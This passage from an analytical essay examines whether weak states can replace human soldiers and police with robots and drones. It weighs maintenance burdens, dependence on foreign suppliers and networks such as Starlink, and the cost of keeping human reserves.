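The weaknesses that make predation common also make machines hard to maintain. A government that can't get wages to a remote regiment will struggle to get batteries and spare parts there. A commander who once claimed pay for ghost soldiers could claim fuel for drones that no longer fly. If poor maintenance keeps half the machines out of service, each working machine costs twice as much, and the number it must replace at p = 0.5 rises from about 8 to 17. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American bomb disposal teams routinely shipped broken robots back to their manufacturers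 in Massachusetts. The US military could wait for them, but a poor state would have to pay for shipping and repairs in foreign currency and leave the road unwatched until the machine came back.

Dependence on foreign suppliers is a drawback even when the machines work. Ukraine has more than 200 manufacturers of ground robots, yet it controls many of the robots through Starlink, an American satellite network, and Russia has begun jamming the frequencies its terminals use. A supplier can raise its prices, stop sending updates or cut off the service when its own government objects to the ruler's actions. It may also be able to view the machines' camera footage. The United States has banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots partly because of their surveillance capabilities. A ruler without domestic manufacturers cannot do the same, as Uganda found when it relied on a Russian company to track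 its vehicles.

Human enforcers can depend on foreign money too. The United States paid much of the cost of the Afghan police, and 30,000 officers lost their pay when donors could not account for them. But unpaid soldiers can keep working for a while in the hope of being paid, as the Spanish infantry in Flanders did for more than a year. A drone that needs a supplier's software may stop flying the day the supplier withdraws that software.

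The ruler can insure against this by keeping some soldiers in reserve. If the ruler keeps one in reserve for every four that a machine replaces, the number each machine must replace at p = 0.5 rises from about 8 to 11. The reserve also needs regular pay and supervision, or the ruler will send unpaid soldiers back to the roads when the machines fail.
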